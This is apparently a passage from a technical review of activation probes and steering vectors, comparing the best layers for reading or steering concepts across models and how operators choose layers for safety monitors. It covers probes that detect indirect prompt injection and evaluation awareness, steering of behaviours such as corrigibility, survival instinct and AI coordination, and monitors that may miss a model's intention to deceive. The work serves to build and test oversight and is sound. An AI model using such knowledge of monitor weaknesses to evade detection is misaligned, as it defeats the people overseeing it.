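Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on prompts with one-word answers, such as the next month in a sequence. Trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probes' accuracy may overstate how well they detect the answer. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November", so a probe that separates these from the rest could be right 98% of the time by always answering "no".

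Failed steering at a layer doesn't prove that the concept is unused there. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering at layer 9, where probes for all its topics performed close to their best. The effect faded within a few layers and never reached the output, possibly because later layers corrected the disturbance. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the end.

### Deleting and swapping layers

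Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they skipped each layer in turn, or swapped it with the next layer, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, but deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but very little in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any layer except the first barely affects predictions. This robustness fits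 Liu and colleagues' proposal that each middle layer supplies a small share of the same overall change.

Lad and colleagues suggest that processing has four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early layers |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties such as a word's meaning in context | Up to about 0.5 |
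| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | From about 0.5, strongest near 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | About the last 0.1 |

Some of the evidence for the midpoint comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions are vague in the first half of the model and become steadily more definite in the second. Neurons that promote particular tokens start to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 0.85 of the depth. Near the end, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. A probe for whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank", was most accurate in the middle layers, but its accuracy was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

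The curves for different models look similar when plotted against relative depth, but Lad and colleagues don't measure how much the stage boundaries vary between models. They caution that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. In the smallest GPT-2, one layer is 8% of the depth, so a final stage covering a tenth of the network is about one layer long. The stages therefore support the claim that processing follows the same broad bands in different models, but they can't show that a concept forms at the same fraction of the depth. The experiments also average over ordinary text, so a layer could be essential for recognising a lie and still have little effect on the average prediction.

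Csordás and colleagues later found a change near the midpoint by another method. In Llama 3.1 70B, they compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. Through most of the first half, the updates tend to point against the stream and partly erase it. Around the middle, they begin to point along it and strengthen what is already there. This result comes from only ten mathematics problems, but it agrees with the logit lens. Csordás and colleagues also cite Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a test of general knowledge but a larger loss on mathematics. How much a model depends on its layers therefore varies with the task.

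### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that carry a fact are also the best ones to change. They located facts by causal tracing, the kind of patching that Liu and colleagues used on a prompt about the Space Needle. The method adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original activity at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

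$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In the paper's Space Needle example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used causal tracing to estimate which layers store each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited each fact at several layers. Its main editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing placed more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation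 in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME almost always works, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what other layers supply. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

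A good layer for editing or steering a model is therefore not necessarily a good layer for a monitor to read, or the reverse. An edit has to override the rest of the model, while a monitor needs only a clear signal on the texts it will see. Henry's pilot also suggests this, since removing a direction at the layer where separation peaked had no more effect than removing it at a matched layer. So the operator should choose the monitor's layer by testing probes on labelled examples, even if an intervention works better at another layer. Interventions are more useful for checking what a probe has learned. If moving the activations along the probe's direction does not change the model's behaviour at any layer, the probe may be detecting vocabulary that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

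### Steering behaviours in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched for the best steering layer for seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. "Myopic reward", for example, means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and "corrigibility" means accepting correction or shutdown. Raj computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer, added or subtracted it, and measured how much the model's preference between the answers changed. Raj then made the final choice using a finer search over nine neighbouring layers and several strengths.

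The table gives the best relative depths, counting layers from 1.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hallucination | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Survival instinct | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
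| AI coordination | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The best depth for intervening varies little between behaviours within a model, but it is much later in Qwen than in the others. The agreement among the two Llama models and Mistral is not evidence about relative depth, because all three have 32 layers. The layer chosen most often for them is 14. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the equivalent would be layer 12 at the same relative depth, layer 14 at the same distance from the input, or layer 10 at the same distance from the output. Qwen's best layers are 18 to 20, later than all three.

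Some of the agreement between behaviours may arise because the model chose between two answers in every test. The best layer could therefore be the one where that choice is easiest to influence. When Raj had the models write freely, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. The layer that best shifts a choice may not be the best one for controlling the behaviour itself.

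### The best layers for reading and steering

Wang and colleagues, in their study of emotion, give both depths for each model. Here they are in the same convention.

| Model | Layers | Best for reading emotion | Best for steering emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

They conclude that the steering depth is stable across architectures and the reading depth is not. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three models, and the result for one of them is doubtful. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect, so its best steering layer may be only slightly better than the others. The reading depths are also unusual, because the probes were trained on emotion in sound or images and then tested on text.

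In the paper, steering in the middle-to-late layers was 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for reading, but this compares four layers with one. Steering only layer 19 of Qwen2.5-Omni was about seven times as effective as steering only the last layer, but the margin of error for layer 19 just included zero.

To explain the steering peak, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs both a readable concept and enough remaining layers to act on the change:

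$$\text{effect at layer } l \;\propto\; \max(0,\ a_l-\theta)\,\times\,\max(0,\ L-l-\tau)$$

Here a_l is the probe's accuracy, θ is the lowest useful accuracy and τ is the number of layers that must remain. The predicted peak was exact in Qwen, off by one layer in Phi-4 and off by nine in MiniCPM. Because θ and τ were fitted separately for each model, giving two adjustable numbers per peak, the successes are weak evidence.

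The formula also fails for Billa's factual answers. It predicts that if probes are accurate at every layer, steering should work best near the input, where the most layers remain. In Gemma-2-2B, steering worked best at relative depths of 0.88 to 0.96. Adding a direction from London to Paris at a relative depth of 0.88 made both Gemma-2-2B and the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at the middle layer had no effect.

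Billa found that the logit lens predicts these late peaks much better than a trained probe. The lens could not read the answers in roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and its accuracy then rose sharply. Steering works here when the added direction, passed through the output step, favours the target word. Successful steering so close to the output may therefore show where a model prepares the word "Paris" rather than where it uses information about cities.

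Reading and steering agree better when the measure of readability doesn't level off. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, scored the activations along the difference-of-means direction and calculated how far apart the two classes were:

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v^+ + v^-)}}$$

where m and v are the mean and variance of each class's scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, while 5 and 10 both give almost exactly 1. A probe's AUROC would show two such layers as equal, although the classes are twice as far apart in one as in the other.

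The steering experiments covered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. On two-option questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best result achieved 97%. There is no comparison with randomly chosen layers, which might also do fairly well if many layers are good for steering.

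In free writing, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the possible improvement when the direction was averaged over all the tokens of a response, but only 33% when it was computed from the last token. In Qwen, the last-token directions for three behaviours separated the classes best at layers 24 to 30 but steered best at layers 14 to 18, counting from 0. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in two of their models. The gap between the two depths therefore depends partly on which tokens are used to compute the direction.

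### Whether use is more consistent than readability

For behaviours and emotions, the best steering depths in these studies run from about 0.38 to 0.75. The best reading depths run from 0.31 to 1.00 in Wang and colleagues' three models alone. Steering depth therefore looks somewhat more consistent across models, though this is partly because steering peaks are easier to locate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering has almost no effect at either end of the network and a clearly stronger effect in between. Probing curves are often flat. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, for example, scores varied by at most 0.04 at depths of 0.375 and above.

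Two studies also found similar best layers for steering the same underlying model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which builds on Qwen2.5, the best single layer was 19 for joy, 18 for anger and 21 for sadness. In Qwen2.5 7B, Raj's best layers for seven different behaviours were 18 to 20. So the best depth for steering may depend more on the model than on the concept, unless the concept is a specific next word.

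Steering depth still varies widely between models, and the differences resemble those in reading depth. Aiersilan's truthfulness probes peaked later in Qwen than in Llama and Mistral, and Raj's steering depths differ in the same way. The two studies tested different concepts, but whatever makes concepts readable later in Qwen2.5 may also make steering work later.

The best layers aren't late in every Qwen model. In Qwen3.5-9B, Hundia and colleagues found that the best layers for two-option questions were no deeper than 0.59. Results can also differ between studies of the same model. The best depth for steering sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.53 in Raj's study and 0.66 in the study by Hundia and colleagues. In the latter, steering raised the share of sycophantic answers only from 86% to 88%, so many layers must have performed almost equally well. The best depth in one model can narrow the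 search for a steering layer in another, but the layer still has to be tested in the new model.

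## Using the same relative depth with a newly trained probe

A full monitoring recipe specifies the labelled examples, the token position, the layer, the probe, and the alarm threshold. One option for an operator who switches to a new model is to keep only the relative depth. They run labelled examples through the new model, fit a new probe at the same fraction of that model's depth, and set a new threshold.

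### The cost of a fixed depth

The cost of reading a model at relative depth s is the AUROC at its best layer minus the AUROC at that depth:

$$\text{cost}(s) = \max_l \text{AUROC}(l) - \text{AUROC}(\text{round}(sL))$$

Both scores have to come from examples that were not used to fit the probes. Ideally, the best layer is chosen on a further set of examples, because picking the highest score inflates it, by up to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models*, which is more than some of the losses in score below.

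Suppose a monitor worked best halfway through the old model, so the operator reads a new 40-layer model at layer 20. In both of these invented profiles, the new model's best layer is 24.

| Layer | Relative depth | AUROC, flat profile | AUROC, narrow peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.940 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.952 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.79 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| 28 | 0.7 | 0.958 | 0.81 |
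| 32 | 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.70 |

The operator misses the best layer by four layers in both cases. This lowers AUROC by 0.003 with the flat profile and by 0.17 with the narrow peak, where the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks wrongly rises from 4% to 21%. A paper that reports only the peak depth would give a relative depth of 0.6 for both.

### Where a fixed depth works well

Sadeghi and Becker tested their fixed depth of 0.44 by probing Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at ten depths from 0.125 to 0.875. They probed for truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", the last meaning the model gave no correct answer to a trivia question in six attempts.

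The profiles varied by at most 0.04 from a depth of 0.375 upward. Probes at the fixed depth did at most 0.006 worse than probes at the best layer. This largest gap was for "unknown" in Llama, where the best layer was at 0.875, twice the fixed depth. Early layers were much worse. At a depth of 0.125, the probe for "unknown" in Gemma did 0.29 worse than at the best layer.

The type of probe and the token position mattered far more than the exact layer. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes adjusted the difference of means for how activations vary within each class, and they scored 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score, instead of reading the last token, lowered the result by 0.04 to 0.10. An operator who copies the depth but changes the probe or the token position could therefore get a much lower score and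 wrongly blame the layer.

Steering was also much more sensitive to depth. In Gemma, the effect of the truthfulness direction fell from 0.56 at a depth of 0.44 to 0.05 at a depth of 0.56.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes between the three models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. The moved probes reached 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons.

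More labels give a clearer view of depth within one model family. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for whether a short factual statement is true. They used 100,000 labels and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the answer.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Cost of using the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
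| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

The number of layers more than triples, but the best relative depth stays between 0.64 and 0.80. This is some of the best evidence for stretching within a family. Manek's peaks for evaluation awareness ranged from 0.02 to 0.97 in six of these sizes, but they came from only 203 pairs of prompts. Wu and Wei don't report how much higher the error is at a fixed relative depth such as 0.7 than at the best layer. At every size, the error falls towards the best layer and rises after it, so 0.7 would be a sensible first guess for the same concept in another Qwen2.5 model.

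### Where the best layers do not line up

The strongest case against a fixed depth concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect such attacks in the material an agent had most recently retrieved. The probes read the activations just before the model began its reply. The test used kinds of task, attack and agent instructions, none of which appeared in the training examples.

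| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 7 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.2 (753B) | 78 | 38 | 0.49 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 24 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 53 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 34 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K3 (2.8T) | 93 | 92 | 0.99 |

Each model's best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.93, but the best layers spanned almost the whole range of relative depths. Dong and colleagues reject a "universal normalized depth" and recommend choosing the layer separately for each model.

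A fixed relative depth can still work well even when the best layer's relative depth varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer is near the end, with an AUROC of 0.976, but the average over all layers is 0.948, so a layer picked at random would score only about 0.03 lower on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best score is 0.926 and the average is 0.718, a gap of about 0.21. These gaps are slightly too large because Dong and colleagues picked the best layers on the test examples.

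The early peak in Qwen3.5-9B also depends on the exact token probed. When Dong and colleagues probed the next token, the best layer moved from 2 to 14, with almost the same AUROC (0.925). An operator who copies a depth therefore has to copy the token position too, but chat templates end the prompt with different tokens in different models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a worse failure. In five of six models, probes on the last token of the prompt worked best somewhere between the middle and the end. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were near chance everywhere else, so a monitor placed at a depth copied from any of the other five would have been useless. The probes were built from only 16 pairs of prompts, and probes built from more pairs might detect a signal that these missed.

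The best layers for probing self-harm are at nearly the same relative depth across models, at the very end of the network. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, probed four small instruction-tuned models on two sets of social media posts. Probe performance rose through the network. The best layer was the last one in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the second-to-last in the other two. They report this as 93% to 97% of the depth, which matches numbering the first layer 0. Numbering it 1 gives 96% to 100%.

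Taken at face value, this result supports reusing a relative depth, but one very different from the 0.44 that worked for truthfulness and sentiment. The exact depth is uncertain, partly because the two datasets had only 400 and 600 posts. On the smaller one, the AUROC varied between test portions with a standard deviation of up to 0.05. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also used the same penalty on the probe's weights at every layer without rescaling the activations. If activations grow with depth, as they do in many models, that penalty constrains late probes less than early ones and could change the shape of the curve.

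Reading from the middle might also reduce performance less than the peaks suggest. In Llama 3.2-3B, the two class averages were furthest apart, relative to the spread within each class, at layer 14 of 28, where the gap was 2.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.972 for the best trained probe at layer 27. The 0.94 may be too high, since the paper describes no held-out posts for that measurement.

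### Why the studies disagree

Probe scores tend to vary little with depth when individual words reveal the label. Wu and Wei tested 14 public safety datasets with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. But on their own pairs of true and false statements, probes on the first layer scored only 0.52 to 0.60. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes already scored 0.82 to 0.89 at an eighth of the depth, so wording probably helped them.

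Difficulty also changes how much AUROC is lost by using the fixed depth instead of the best layer, even when the profile keeps the same shape. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). Suppose d at the fixed depth is five sixths of its value at the best layer.

| Concept | d at best layer | AUROC | d at fixed depth | AUROC | Cost |
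|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 0.983 | 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.022 |
| Harder | 1.5 | 0.856 | 1.25 | 0.812 | 0.044 |
| Barely readable | 0.3 | 0.584 | 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.014 |

The same proportional loss of signal lowers the probe's score twice as much for the harder concept as for the easy one. For a barely readable concept, the score drops little, because there is little signal to lose even at the best layer. This may partly explain why using the last layer instead of the best one lowers the score by 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 0.018 in the largest, where truth is much easier to read.

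The largest differences between layers appear when the test examples differ from the training examples. Sadeghi and Becker tested new questions and reviews from the same datasets, while Dong and colleagues tested new attacks in new environments. On the training examples, Qwen3.5-9B's profile was almost flat, with an average AUROC of 0.982 and a best of 0.997. On the new attacks, the average fell to 0.718. Most layers had evidently learned something specific to the training attacks, and the training scores did not show this. The profile on new attacks is the relevant one for an operator, because a monitor constantly receives new kinds of input.

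### Choosing the layer with a validation sweep

An alternative to reusing another model's relative depth is to train a probe at each layer of the new model and use the layer that does best on validation examples. This takes little extra computing, so the main limit is usually the number of labeled examples.

Wu and Wei's results give a rough idea of the cost in labels. They fitted this curve to the error, 1 − AUROC, of single-layer truth probes:

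$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B^{g}}{B^{g} + (D\sqrt{N})^{g}}$$

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of training labels, and E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For Qwen2.5, B is about 304 and g is 0.61, and the curve predicts a remaining error of 0.077 for the 32B model. It also predicts that setting aside a fifth of the labels for validation would raise the error by 0.014 with 100 labels, 0.007 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 10,000. The curve is typically off by 0.025, which is more than any of these increases, so they are only a guide. The operator can avoid the increase by refitting the probe on all the labels after choosing the layer.

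A small validation set can rule out bad layers. With 100 examples of each class and an AUROC around 0.86, the standard error is about 0.027. That is too large to rank the layers on a plateau but small enough to detect a loss of 0.2, like the average loss in Qwen3.5-9B.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small set of labelled examples. The operator splits the set into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses this method for each of five models to choose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the strength of the penalty on the weights together. For most of their models, Wu and Wei try only the relative depths 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, which takes less computation.

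None of this helps if the validation examples are too similar to the training examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, a sweep over familiar attacks would have made nearly every layer look excellent. Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the layer with a small separate calibration set. That set should include attacks or situations that the probe has not seen. Training the probe may take more labels than the sweep. In Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 examples had an AUROC of 0.909 on the new attacks, compared with 0.976 for one trained on about 32,000.

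It may be possible to choose the layer without labels. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, use the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. To estimate this dimension, d, they divide the distance from each activation to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. Under the assumptions of their estimator, the average logarithm of this ratio is 1/d, so an average of 0.1 means a dimension of 10. They pick the first layer where d peaks, skipping small peaks after which d keeps rising.

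On five sets of questions, choosing the layer by relative depth did about as well as choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. The average AUROC was 0.725 with both methods in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.853 against 0.846 in Mistral-7B. The methods differed more on single datasets. On TriviaQA in Llama, relative depth scored 0.752 and validation loss 0.786, while on summaries by Mistral, relative depth was ahead by 0.06 on average. Choosing the layer by relative depth requires no labels, but training the probe still does.

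### Avoiding the choice of a layer

Another option is to read several layers at once. *PARALLAX* (2026) joins the activations from relative depths of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 into one vector and fits a single probe to it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six layers at relative depths between 0.30 and 0.90. Its simpler versions fit a separate probe at each layer and average those with a training loss below 0.6, where guessing between two equally common classes gives a loss of 0.69. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) ranks all the layers by cross-validation and averages the predictions of the best five.

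A probe trained on the joined activations of four layers has four times as many weights to learn as a single-layer probe, while averaging keeps each probe the same size. Dong and colleagues found that joining three neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.964 to 0.956. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) mainly studies probes that compare activations from the whole network with a set of anchors, but it also tests ordinary probes on all layers together. Linear probes did about as well as a single-layer probe at a depth of 0.8, and small neural networks did worse.

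With enough labels, a probe that reads every layer at every token can outperform one that reads a single layer. Wu and Wei compared such a probe with their single-layer probe. In Qwen2.5 7B, the larger probe has 100,352 weights and the single-layer probe has 3,584. In the 32B model, the single-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better with more. With a million labels, the larger probe's lead was 0.08 in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. Some of that lead may come from reading more tokens rather than more layers.

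Reading a fixed set of depths still works only if the concept is readable at one or more of them. Of the eight peaks that Dong and colleagues found, only one falls between 0.60 and 0.85, and only three between 0.30 and 0.90. A set that includes some very early and very late layers would be safer for an unfamiliar model, if cross-validation on varied examples can remove the layers that don't work.

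For some concepts, the operator can keep the monitor on the old model. Dong and colleagues ran transcripts from other agents through Qwen3-8B, and its existing probe, without retraining, detected injected instructions about as well as probes fitted to the agents' own activations. This requires running a second model, and it works because the injected instructions are in the text, which any model can read. It would be much less useful for detecting something that only the new model's activations might reveal, such as an intention to deceive that leaves no trace in its text.
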